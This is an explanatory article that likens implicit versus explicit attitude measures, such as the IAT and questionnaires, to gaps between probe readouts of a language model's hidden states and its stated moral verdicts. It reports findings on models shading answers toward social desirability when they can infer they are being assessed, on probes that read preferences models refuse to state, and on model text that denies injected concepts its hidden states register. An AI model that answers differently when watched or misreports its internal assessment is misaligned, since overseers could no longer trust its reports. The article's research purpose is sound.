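# Implicit and explicit attitude measures as an analogy for gaps between a language model's internal readouts and its answers

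## What are implicit tests, self-reports, probes and stated verdicts?

Psychologists measure attitudes in two broad ways. In an explicit measure, or self-report, they ask respondents directly about their thoughts or feelings. In an implicit measure, they give respondents a different task and infer the attitude from their speed, errors or choices. Many psychologists hoped that implicit measures would reveal attitudes that people cannot or will not report. The best-known implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), became one of the most widely used tools in social psychology.

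A similar pair of measures now exists for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher can ask a model a moral question and record its answer, which is the model's stated verdict. The researcher can also examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the question. A probe, a simple classifier trained on such numbers, turns them into an internal readout, which is a score for a concept such as moral wrongness.

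Suppose Maya's friend has spent a year on a novel and wants her opinion. Maya found it dull, but she tells him she loved it to spare his feelings. A researcher asks a language model whether the lie was acceptable or wrong, and the model answers "acceptable". A probe on the same model returns "wrong" for the same question. This disagreement is a probe–output gap, and anyone who wants to know how the model judges kind lies needs a reason to prefer one result to the other. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty when a person's questionnaire and IAT gave conflicting results.

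### Self-reports and the word "implicit"

Most explicit measures of attitudes are rating scales. On a Likert scale, respondents rate how strongly they agree with each statement. On a semantic differential, they give a rating between two opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". *Teachers’ Implicit Attitudes Toward Ethnic Minority Students* points out that respondents know what the researcher wants to find out with both types of scale.

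Psychologists use "implicit" in two senses. It can describe a measure that gets at an attitude without asking for it, or a mental process or representation that works automatically or outside awareness. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two senses and recommends the first, because researchers readily agree on whether a test asks a direct question but find it much harder to agree on how automatic a response is. Other psychologists, including Jan De Houwer, use "implicit" to mean "automatic". In the first sense, calling the IAT an implicit measure does not settle whether anything unconscious lies behind the score.

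### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998, and by 2021 it had appeared in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles. Words or pictures appear one at a time on a screen, and the respondent sorts each into its category by pressing a left or right key as quickly and accurately as possible. Two of the categories are targets, which the researcher wants to know how people evaluate. The other two are attributes, usually pleasant and unpleasant. *Implicit association tests for all* (Santos, Do Bú and colleagues, 2026) explains the test with flowers and insects as the targets.

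The standard version has seven blocks of trials. With the trial counts that Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, give for a large online dataset, a flower–insect IAT runs like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | flowers or pleasant | insects or unpleasant |
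| 4 | 40 | flowers or pleasant | insects or unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | insects | flowers |
| 6 | 20 | insects or pleasant | flowers or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | insects or pleasant | flowers or unpleasant |

In blocks 1 and 2, respondents practice each sorting rule alone. In blocks 3 and 4, they apply both rules at once, sorting "tulip" and "joy" to the left and "wasp" and "agony" to the right. Target and attribute words alternate, so respondents have to keep switching rules. Block 5 swaps the sides for flowers and insects. Blocks 6 and 7 then repeat the combined task with the new pairing, in which "wasp" shares a key with "joy". Respondents only sort words and never report what they think of insects. Some respondents do the two pairings in the opposite order.

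Researchers infer the strength of an association from response speed. A person who associates pleasant things more strongly with flowers than with insects should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, and so respond faster in them.

Take a respondent who averages 660 milliseconds when flowers share a key with pleasant words and 780 milliseconds when insects do. The standard deviation, which measures how widely single response times scatter around their average, is 240 milliseconds over all those trials pooled together. The IAT score, called D, is the difference between the averages divided by this pooled standard deviation:

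D = (780 − 660) / 240 = 120 / 240 = 0.5

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for general slowness. Another respondent might take twice as long over everything, with averages of 1,320 and 1,560 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 480. The raw difference doubles to 240 milliseconds, but D is still 0.5. Early studies reported the raw difference. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared alternative scoring rules on large datasets from public IATs on the internet, which led to the D score. *The relationship between explicit and implicit personality* lists a weaker link to a person's overall speed as one of the D score's advantages.

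*A registered report on how implicit pro-rich bias is shaped* describes the full scoring procedure, which has a few more steps. Scorers discard any trial slower than 10 seconds. They replace the time for each wrong key press with the average correct time in that block plus 600 milliseconds, so that errors count as slow responses. They then subtract block 3 from block 6 and block 4 from block 7, divide each difference by the pooled standard deviation of its two blocks, and average the results. If the short blocks gave 150/250 = 0.6 and the long blocks 92/230 = 0.4, D would again be 0.5. Scorers also drop any respondent who answers in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since people that fast are pressing keys without regard to accuracy.

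D can range from −2 to 2. A D of zero means the respondent was equally fast under both pairings, and the sign depends only on which pairing the scorer subtracts from the other. Project Implicit, a website where the public can take IATs, used to label scores from 0.15 as weak, from 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong, so a D of 0.5 would have counted as moderate. The site has since changed its feedback.

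Other implicit measures don't use the double sorting. In evaluative priming, respondents briefly see the thing under study (the prime) and then classify an adjective as good or bad. If pictures of insects speed up responses to bad adjectives and slow responses to good ones, the researcher infers a negative attitude to insects. *An inkblot for attitudes* (2005) introduced the affect misattribution procedure, in which respondents see a prime and then judge whether something ambiguous, such as a Chinese character they cannot read, is pleasant. They tend to rate characters as more pleasant after pleasant primes, even when told to ignore the primes, as *Watch the target! Effects in the affective misattribution procedure become weaker* describes. The score is usually the proportion of answers that match the prime, so it depends on choices rather than speed.

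### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The model's answer comes from the hidden state of the last token (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*). *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, and a larger model from the same family with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. In the small model, a question of twenty tokens produces 320 hidden states, or about 655,000 unlabeled numbers.

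A linear probe reduces one hidden state to one score:

s = w·h + b

In this formula, h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w·h multiplies each number in h by its matching weight and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the result so that zero falls between the two classes. For a probe of moral wrongness, a score above zero counts as "wrong" and a score below zero counts as "acceptable".

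A researcher finds the weights using short descriptions of conduct, or vignettes, that already have moral labels, usually from people. For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), participants marked each of 300 scenarios in which someone breaks a moral rule as "Blame", "Support" or "Neutral". There are also ready-made collections, such as Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, all three of which *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) credits. The researcher runs every vignette through the model, saves a hidden state for each, and looks for weights that give high scores to one class and low scores to the other.

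The simplest recipe takes the average hidden state of each class and subtracts one from the other. Imagine a model whose hidden states hold only two numbers. The vignettes labelled "wrong" average (3, 1) and those labelled "acceptable" average (1, 2). Subtraction gives w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 puts zero exactly halfway between the averages. Maya's lie produces the hidden state (2.5, 1), so

s = 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5

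and the probe reads "wrong". A story about someone who returns a lost wallet produces (1, 1.5) and scores 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2, "acceptable". The average "wrong" vignette scores 2.5, so the probe places Maya's lie on the wrong side but closer to the border than a typical offence.

Real probes work the same way with thousands of numbers. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put hidden states on a common scale, then use the difference of averages for three questions: whether a proposed answer is correct, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a response is safe. Reblitz-Richardson instead uses a training algorithm to adjust the weights over 50 passes through the examples. Each probe learns 2,049 numbers from 64 sentences, half about a given moral theme, such as care or loyalty, and half matched but neutral. A high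 score means that a text touches on the theme, not that it describes something wrong, because the labels didn't separate right from wrong.

Whoever builds a probe also chooses which hidden state to use. It can come from any layer, and it can belong to the last token before the answer, as in the work of Jang and colleagues, or be an average over the whole sentence, as in Reblitz-Richardson's. Whichever is used, training a probe doesn't change the model or its answers.

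Researchers usually judge a probe by its decodability, which is how accurately it recovers the labels of examples it was not trained on. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe that separates "wrong" from "acceptable" vignettes, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "wrong" vignette scores higher than a randomly chosen "acceptable" one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Jang and colleagues' probe for correct answers reached 0.815 under its ordinary question.

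### Stated verdicts and the logit margin

After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable as the next token. The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two possible answer words. Liga and colleagues, for instance, give models the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and measure how much they favour permissive words such as "justified" over restrictive ones such as "wrong".

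Suppose that for Maya's lie the logit of "acceptable" is 5.0 and that of "wrong" is 3.8, a margin of 1.2 in favour of "acceptable". A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so "acceptable" is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as "wrong". If these were the only words allowed, their probabilities would be 77% and 23%. Software that always picks the more probable word would print "acceptable" every time, while software that samples words according to their probabilities would print "wrong" in roughly 23 runs out of 100. The stated verdict is the word printed, and the margin measures how close the two logits were.

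The margin of 1.2 and the probe score of 1.5 are on different scales. The size of a probe score depends on how its builder scaled the hidden states and the weights, so subtracting one number from the other is meaningless. For a single case, a researcher can compare which side of the border each score falls on, and in Maya's case the sides differ. Across many cases, a researcher can check whether the two scores rise and fall together.

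A stated verdict also depends on the question asked. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models three questions about reporting someone: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?". The first asks for a moral verdict, the second for a prediction about human behaviour and the third for the model's own decision, so a model can answer the three differently without contradiction. The reply format varies too. Jang and colleagues ask for "Yes or No" on some questions and "A for correct or B for incorrect" on others. When a chatbot replies in paragraphs, someone has to decide what verdict the text gives, and a margin between two words no longer captures the whole answer.

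Jang and colleagues use "judgment" for the assessment a model makes internally, "verdict" for the response it produces, and "readout" for the linear predictor a researcher applies to the hidden state. Distinguishing readouts from judgments is useful because a readout is fallible evidence about a judgment, just as a D score is fallible evidence about an attitude.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

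A correlation, written r, measures how closely the scores from two such instruments follow a straight line. If people take the flower–insect IAT and also rate how much they prefer flowers, r is 1 when their pairs of scores all lie on a rising line, 0 when the scores have no linear relation, and −1 when the pairs all lie on a falling line. The square of r is the variance explained, or the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance, and one of 0.3 explains 9%.

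Reliability is how far a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or rebuilds the instrument in an equally reasonable way. The classical theory of testing treats an observed score X as a stable part T plus random error E, and defines reliability as a ratio of variances:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Researchers can't observe T, so they estimate the ratio. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Internal consistency is how well different parts of one test, such as two halves of the trials in an IAT, agree with each other. It can be higher than test–retest reliability, because a passing mood affects both halves of a single session but may be gone by the next. For a probe, the counterparts of a retest include rewording the question and retraining the probe on different vignettes.

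Under the classical theory, the correlation between test and retest scores equals the stable share of the variance. It doesn't need to be squared, because both scores contain their own error. A retest correlation of 0.6 therefore means that 60% of the variance is stable. Reliability also affects how precise one person's score is. Cummins and Hussey give the standard error of measurement as SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the test–retest reliability. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error is 10 × √0.25 = 5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a person who scores 50 has an interval of about 40 to 60.

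Unreliable measures also correlate less with other measures. In classical test theory, the observed correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their stable parts multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, two perfectly correlated attitudes will show a correlation of only √0.4, or about 0.63.

A reliable measure gives consistent scores, but they can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy. Validity concerns what a score means. Construct validity is how well the evidence as a whole supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after, such as a preference for flowers or a model's assessment that an act is wrong. One threat to construct validity is method variance, the differences in scores that come from the type of task. For example, two tests that both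 time key presses may correlate partly because some people are better at key-pressing tasks, whatever their attitudes.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a score does not just track something that tends to accompany its target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses two artificial scores to show why accuracy cannot supply this evidence. Klein's examples concern things like sentiment in restaurant reviews, but the same construction works for moral judgments. Suppose T is 1 for a wrong act and 0 for an acceptable one, and N is 1 if the vignette mentions someone crying and 0 otherwise. The first score is T and the second is T + 0.5N. Under the second score, every wrong act gets at least 1 and every acceptable act at most 0.5, so both scores separate the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But adding crying to a vignette about an acceptable act raises the second score and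 not the first. To tell the scores apart, a researcher has to hold T fixed and change N.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts separately measured behaviour, such as how a person treats a stranger. Incremental validity is how much a score adds to the prediction from another measure. If a questionnaire explains 10% of the variance in some behaviour and the questionnaire and an IAT together explain 12%, the IAT's increment is two percentage points, however well it predicts alone. To extend the example of Maya's lie, a researcher could give a model many chances to tell kind lies of its own, predict from its stated verdicts which ones it will tell, and measure how much adding the probe's scores improves the prediction.

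## Why trust an indirect reading over what is said, and do the reasons hold?

Maya's friend asked her directly what she thought of his novel and got a false answer. Psychologists who study prejudice had the same trouble with questionnaires. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s people acted shocked when researchers asked if they were prejudiced, while disparities in hiring, housing and criminal justice persisted.

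People may be unwilling or unable to report an attitude, and the argument for implicit measures is that a test which never asks for the attitude avoids both problems. This claim needs its own evidence, because a weakness in questionnaires is no reason to prefer the IAT if the IAT has the same weakness.

### How psychologists made the case

One early way to deal with people's unwillingness to report their attitudes honestly was to keep asking them directly but make them think a lie would be detected. Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, falsely told participants that a physiological monitor could measure the direction and strength of their emotional responses. Participants then had to predict what the machine would show about their attitudes. Jones and Sigall assumed that nobody wants a machine to contradict them, and they convinced participants that the device worked in each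 of their four experiments. Ostrom (1973), in *The bogus pipeline*, compared the procedure with ordinary rating scales and found no established advantage except perhaps greater sensitivity. In later experiments, the procedure generally shifted answers in the direction expected of more candid respondents.

The bogus pipeline can only work on people who know their own attitudes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave a reason to doubt that people know themselves that well. They reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced their response, unaware of the response itself, or unaware that one affected the other. They argued that when people explain their own responses, they often rely on ideas about what would plausibly cause them rather than on introspection. Someone who dislikes a film because of a bad dinner beforehand may sincerely blame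 the plot.

Two lines of research then produced tests that did not depend on honest or accurate reports. Gawronski traces both in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism* (2019). In 1995, Russell Fazio and colleagues developed evaluative priming from the idea that an attitude is a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. If the link is strong enough, seeing the thing activates the evaluation automatically, whether or not the person wants it to. This line of research did not claim that people are unaware of their attitudes. Also in 1995, Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji drew on research into implicit memory, in which past experiences affect people who cannot recall them. Their proposal that attitudes could work the same way inspired the IAT.

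Fazio's approach therefore mainly addresses people's unwillingness to report their attitudes accurately, and Greenwald and Banaji's mainly addresses their inability to do so. *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research* (Fazio and Olson, 2003) presents the new tests as something behavioural scientists had long wanted, a way around response biases and other problems with direct reports. Inzlicht recalls that researchers called them "bona fide pipelines", in contrast to the "bogus pipeline".

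The idea that people edit their answers has good support. Gawronski cites several studies in which implicit and explicit measures of prejudice agreed more closely among people with little motivation to control prejudiced reactions than among people with a lot. We would expect this if people report the attitudes they have no wish to hide. *Biased by our imaginings* describes an experiment by Jason Nier that varied the incentive to be honest. When participants believed that the researchers could assess their true attitudes, their IAT scores were significantly related to their answers on a questionnaire, the Modern Racism Scale.

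### The matching case for probes

Chatbots also answer under pressure, but theirs comes from training. Developers reward a model for answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. The reward depends on the text, and ordinary training sets no target for a hidden state, such as the one at layer 10.

Suppose a model learned from its original training text that kind lies are wrong, and raters then preferred answers that excuse such lies. Training on those preferences could leave the model's assessment in the middle layers unchanged and alter only the later steps that turn it into words. The model would then answer "acceptable" about Maya's lie while a probe on a middle layer still returned "wrong".

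This argument shows that such a gap is possible, not that any particular gap arose this way. Training also adjusts the weights of the middle layers, so it could equally change the assessment itself. The argument no longer holds if a developer starts rewarding a model for its probe scores, because the hidden states would then be under the same direct pressure as the answers.

Some evidence suggests that models give answers that make them look good. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, cite a 2024 finding by Salecha and colleagues that models' questionnaire answers shift towards what is socially desirable when they can infer that someone is assessing them. Models decline to answer some other questions, which leaves a researcher who relies on stated verdicts with no data.

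*What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to get around refusals. It used models such as Llama 2 and the first Mistral, which later systems have far surpassed. If a user asked such a model whether African Americans or Caucasians were "more positive", it declined to answer and explained the harms of racial insensitivity. Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether its hidden states nevertheless favoured one group.

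They first trained a probe on harmless comparisons that the models would make, such as which of two emotions is more positive or which of two numbers is larger. For each pair, the probe takes the hidden state at each of the two words and works with the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h_a − h_b)))

Here h_a and h_b are the two hidden states and w is again the probe's weights. If w·(h_a − h_b) is 0.8, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, and the probe picks a. For seven of the thirteen models, the training labels were the model's own answers, so the probe learned to recover that model's preferences rather than a human's. For the other six, the labels came from people who had sorted the words into positive and negative.

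Tang and colleagues then applied the trained probe to pairs of nationalities, religions, political positions and genders. They measured each group's win rate, the share of pairs in which the probe picks that group's member. For example, 20 European and 20 African nationalities form 400 pairs, and if the probe picks the European one in 300, Europe's win rate is 75%. A model with no preference should score near 50%. The probe on Mistral favoured Europe over Africa, Christianity over Judaism and left-wing over right-wing politics, although Mistral itself declined to answer.

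The probe did well on the harmless comparisons. For Mistral, its accuracy across the layers averaged about 94% on actions and emotions and 79% on numbers. Its error rate over all the models was about a quarter lower than an older method's, which checks whether a word's vector lies closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. But Tang and colleagues could compare the probe with the models' answers only where the models answered. Extending the probe from "happy or sad" to "Italy or Ethiopia" assumes that the same direction in the hidden states means the same thing in both, and when a model refuses to answer, there is nothing to test that assumption against.

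### Do implicit measures escape the wish to look good?

If social pressure did not affect the IAT, its scores should not depend on who will see them. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which more than 150 straight students took an IAT on attitudes to gay people. The researchers told half of the students that their results would stay private and the other half that the researchers would see them. Students who expected the researchers to see their results showed significantly less bias.

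Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that implicit measures are not protected from such influences. *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?*, a set of lecture slides by Toffalini, quotes their figures from a study comparing public and private testing. Public testing lowered bias on a gay–straight IAT by 0.40 standard deviations, self-reported homophobia by 0.17, and self-reported heterosexism, a related attitude, by 0.35. It therefore affected the IAT scores at least as much as the questionnaire scores.

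People can also change their implicit scores on purpose. Toffalini quotes Corneille and Gawronski's evidence that scores show less bias when researchers tell participants that their job is to be as unprejudiced as possible. Inzlicht adds that scores can shift with the race of the experimenter. The effect of that instruction shows that people can influence their scores, but not how often they do so in an ordinary session. The public-testing result is more worrying for the IAT because the researchers did not ask anyone to fake.

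How much people edit their self-reports is also less clear than the case for implicit measures suggested. According to Toffalini's summary, people who score high on general scales of socially desirable responding do not show weaker agreement between implicit and explicit measures. Yet the studies that Gawronski cites did find weaker agreement among people motivated to control prejudice. These results could both hold if people edit their answers on particular topics where they feel bound by a social norm, and a general scale does not detect this.

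Researchers can still reasonably think that social pressure leads people to misreport their attitudes about race or sexuality, but the claim that implicit measures are immune to this pressure fails. A researcher who sees a low questionnaire score and a high IAT score may still suspect the questionnaire, but has to show that the pressure affected the questionnaire score more than the IAT score.

### Do people know what their implicit scores will be?

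Many researchers took low correlations between implicit and explicit measures as a sign that people are unaware of what the IAT measures. Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this directly in 2014 by asking participants to predict their scores on several IATs about social groups before taking them. According to Gawronski, the comparisons involved Black, Asian and Latino people, celebrities and children.

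The analysis compares each person's pattern of predictions with their scores. If Maya predicts her strongest bias on one test and her weakest on another, and the IATs rank them the same way, she has shown some knowledge of her own responses. The median correlation within a person was about 0.65. Accuracy was high even among participants who had never taken an IAT or knew little about it, and it did not depend on whether the researchers described the IAT as a measure of "true beliefs" or of "cultural associations". The same participants' ordinary self-reports had the usual low correlations with the IAT, so a low correlation does not by itself show that people lack awareness.

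Later work mostly replicated the result. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications and found an average within-person correlation of 0.56 after correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online, and 0.60 for students and 0.36 for the general public. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, so they are not independent confirmation. The lower online and public figures also suggest that laboratory studies of students overstate how well people predict.

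Many people who take an IAT on Project Implicit are still surprised by the result. Gawronski attributes some of this surprise to the labels. A person may correctly expect a small preference, call it mild, and then find that the website labels the same score moderate. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, compared people's predictions of their scores for food and for social groups. Participants predicted the patterns of their scores about equally well in both, but they tended to use "mild" for social-group scores that they would have called "moderate" or "strong" for food. They evidently knew the order of their preferences but chose gentler words for the socially awkward ones.

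Predicting one's own score accurately does not prove introspection, because people could infer it from their explicit attitudes toward a group or from what they know about other people. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) tested whether such shared knowledge could explain the accuracy. For five IATs on gender stereotypes, people's own predictions matched their scores better than either the predictions of randomly chosen others or the typical pattern. Shared knowledge therefore can't fully explain the accuracy, but people could still have based their predictions on their explicit attitudes, which also differ from person to person.

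*Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2024) tested whether people could predict their implicit attitudes without relying on their explicit ones. The laboratory experiments created new attitudes and were designed to move participants' explicit and implicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that anyone who inferred the implicit attitude from the explicit one would get it wrong. Across four studies with 4,448 participants, predictions were either unrelated to implicit scores or accurate only among people whose two attitudes happened to agree.

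*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports eight experiments, with 6,794 participants, that shifted explicit attitudes one way (a standardized effect of 0.49) and implicit attitudes the other way (0.20). Participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes shifted in the same direction as their explicit attitudes (0.31). The relationship between individuals' predictions and their implicit scores was 0.38 when explicit and implicit attitudes were aligned, but only 0.11 when they were not. The experiments used both the IAT and evaluative priming, so the finding is not specific to one test.

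These results are the best available evidence that people can lack direct access to an implicit attitude. But the attitudes were only minutes old, and people may need more time or repetition to notice one. *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik and Bayha, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 204 people were subliminally shown an unfamiliar stimulus either 30 times or not at all. Only those shown it 30 times accurately predicted their own implicit evaluations of it. Because the exposures were too brief to see, these participants had little besides the attitude itself on which to base a prediction. This one small experiment does not outweigh the eight large ones, but it weakens the case for a general rule that people only infer their implicit attitudes.

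Nisbett and Wilson's review does not settle the dispute either, because its evidence is mainly about the causes and effects of attitudes and gives little reason to think that people cannot say what their attitude is. Gawronski distinguishes awareness of an attitude from awareness of its origins and of its effects on behaviour. A person can know that she dislikes insects without knowing why, and the origins of self-reported attitudes are as obscure as those of implicit ones.

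A more promising reason to trust an indirect measure is that people may not notice how an attitude affects their behaviour. In a 2003 study by Gawronski and colleagues, people with more implicit bias on an IAT interpreted ambiguous behaviour by a member of another group more negatively, even if they were motivated to control prejudice. Explicit bias was not related to these interpretations. But the IAT used faces and the questionnaire asked about cultural differences and group relations, so the difference could come from the content of the two measures. In *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, Gawronski and Corneille (2024) conclude that there is little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, the causes of those attitudes or their effects on behaviour. The experiments with newly created attitudes now provide some evidence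 that people can be unaware of the attitude itself, at least in the laboratory.

### Corneille and Gawronski's other objections

Corneille and Gawronski reject six supposed advantages of implicit measures, including immunity to social pressure, access to the unconscious, and a unique ability to capture automatic processes. They argue that self-reports can also capture automatic processes if researchers impose time pressure, or ask respondents to ignore some influence and measure how far it affects them anyway. For instance, researchers might ask respondents to judge job candidates' suitability while disregarding the candidates' looks.

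Another supposed advantage of implicit measures is that they detect simple associations in memory, regardless of what a person believes. Toffalini gives the example of someone who knows that vaccines do not cause autism but still associates the two words. However, Corneille and Gawronski cite a meta-analysis which found that implicit measures were highly sensitive to whether a statement is true and how it relates two things. So we can't assume that a score is independent of belief and reflects only that two ideas often occur together.

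They also deny that implicit measures reveal especially deep-rooted attitudes, since a single statement can change an implicit score. They answer the remaining claim, that implicit measures uniquely reveal the prejudice of whole communities, by arguing that regional averages of implicit scores and self-reports are usually redundant, with correlations as high as 0.94. *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) lists the advantages they see in self-reports: higher reliability, better prediction of behaviour, and more flexibility in what researchers can ask.

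In *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’*, Corneille and Gawronski (2025) summarize and answer a critical commentary by Moreau. Moreau's main objection was that a score only needs to be stable over time if the thing it measures is stable. A thermometer that gave the same reading every day would be a bad one. Corneille and Gawronski agree, but point out that researchers often use implicit scores to predict later behaviour, and a passing state is of little use for that.

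Moreau also suggests that self-reports may be too coarse to detect small changes from one situation to the next. Corneille and Gawronski answer that psychologists have validated many questionnaires for momentary states, and that they know of no evidence that implicit measures do better. Another objection is that comparing the two on prediction is unfair, because implicit measures are meant for broad attitudes that people cannot consciously access. Corneille and Gawronski respond that breadth is not obviously an advantage, and that Moreau offers no evidence that people cannot access these attitudes.

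Finally, Moreau proposed using both types of measure together, so that differences between their results would separate lasting traits from passing fluctuations. Corneille and Gawronski think such differences are hard or impossible to interpret, because a questionnaire and an IAT differ in many other ways. They would instead compare a questionnaire about traits with one about momentary states. Their objection also applies to comparing a probe with a model's answer, since these differ in even more ways than an IAT and a questionnaire.

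The 2025 reply makes clear that their conclusion applies to the IAT and similar tests, not to every task that uses response times or to indirect measurement in general. Inzlicht also reports Gawronski's caveat that people may well behave in biased ways without noticing, even if an IAT is a poor way to find out. The IAT's bad record therefore does not count directly against probes. It does show that pointing out the faults of self-reports was not enough to justify trusting the IAT, which turned out to share several of them.

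### Can a model report its own internal state?

The claim that language models cannot report what happens inside them is easier to test than the same claim about people, because a researcher can change a model's internal activity and ask the model about the change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude. To get a pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity on two texts that differed in one respect and subtracted one recording from the other. For example, subtracting the activity for ordinary text from the activity for text in capital letters gave a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's hidden states while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

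Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study but no longer current, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. In one case, the model described something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. With nothing injected, none of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

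Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report of its own state introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own earlier text does not qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just producing the word that the injected concept favours. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly, but asking whether the model notices anything unusual makes it less likely that the model is just producing a favoured word, since the injected concept does not by itself favour "yes".

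With a 20% detection rate and no false alarms, a model's report of an injected thought is much stronger evidence than its denial. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 50 of 100 trials. A report of an injected thought is then almost certainly right. The model would deny an injection in 90 trials, including 40 in which it missed one, so a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

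Lindsey warns that when a model correctly reports an injected thought, only the detection and the name of the concept are verified, and the model's further remarks about how the thought feels may be made up. Martorell and Bianchi mention later work in which a model's hidden states registered an injected concept although its text denied it. So models have some access to their own states, but a model's silence or denial is weak evidence that a state is absent. It is unclear how far the ability to notice an injected concept extends to noticing a moral assessment that the model formed by itself.

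### What happens when researchers ask for a rating

Martorell and Bianchi compared models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probe readings from the same models, during ordinary conversations with nothing injected. They used eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model, which played the user.

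To build a wellbeing probe, the researchers instructed each model to act happy or sad and collected its hidden states while it answered neutral questions. They then took the difference between the two averages, adjusting for how much each number in the hidden states varied. To check the probes without using any ratings, they told a model to reply in the happiest way possible, removed the instruction before taking the reading, and expected a higher probe score than for a sad reply. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of eight models and four states, and significantly in 31.

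After every turn, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". They took the average of all ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, rather than the digit the model would have printed. A model that gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 has a rating of 7.4. They left each question and its answer out of the rest of the conversation so that the ratings could not influence later turns.

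They also read the probes at different points. They averaged one reading over the model's last reply before the rating question, and took another at the first position of its answer, where the model is about to produce a digit. For comparison, they took a reading at the same position after the user's real next message, with no rating question.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's internal state before the question. Over ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus went up while the probe scores went down. Within turns, a rise of one standard deviation in the probe score before the question went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state being rated, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the score after the question. Among the combinations with a significant positive relation, probe scores taken before the question explained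 2.0% of the variance in ratings, and those taken after it explained 13.6%.

The rating question also changed the probe scores. The score after the rating question differed from the score after the user's real next message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The shift was not uniform, so it also changed how conversations ranked against each other. Scores at the start of two consecutive replies, with no rating question between them, correlated at a median of 0.50, but the score after the rating question correlated with the score after the real next message at only 0.12.

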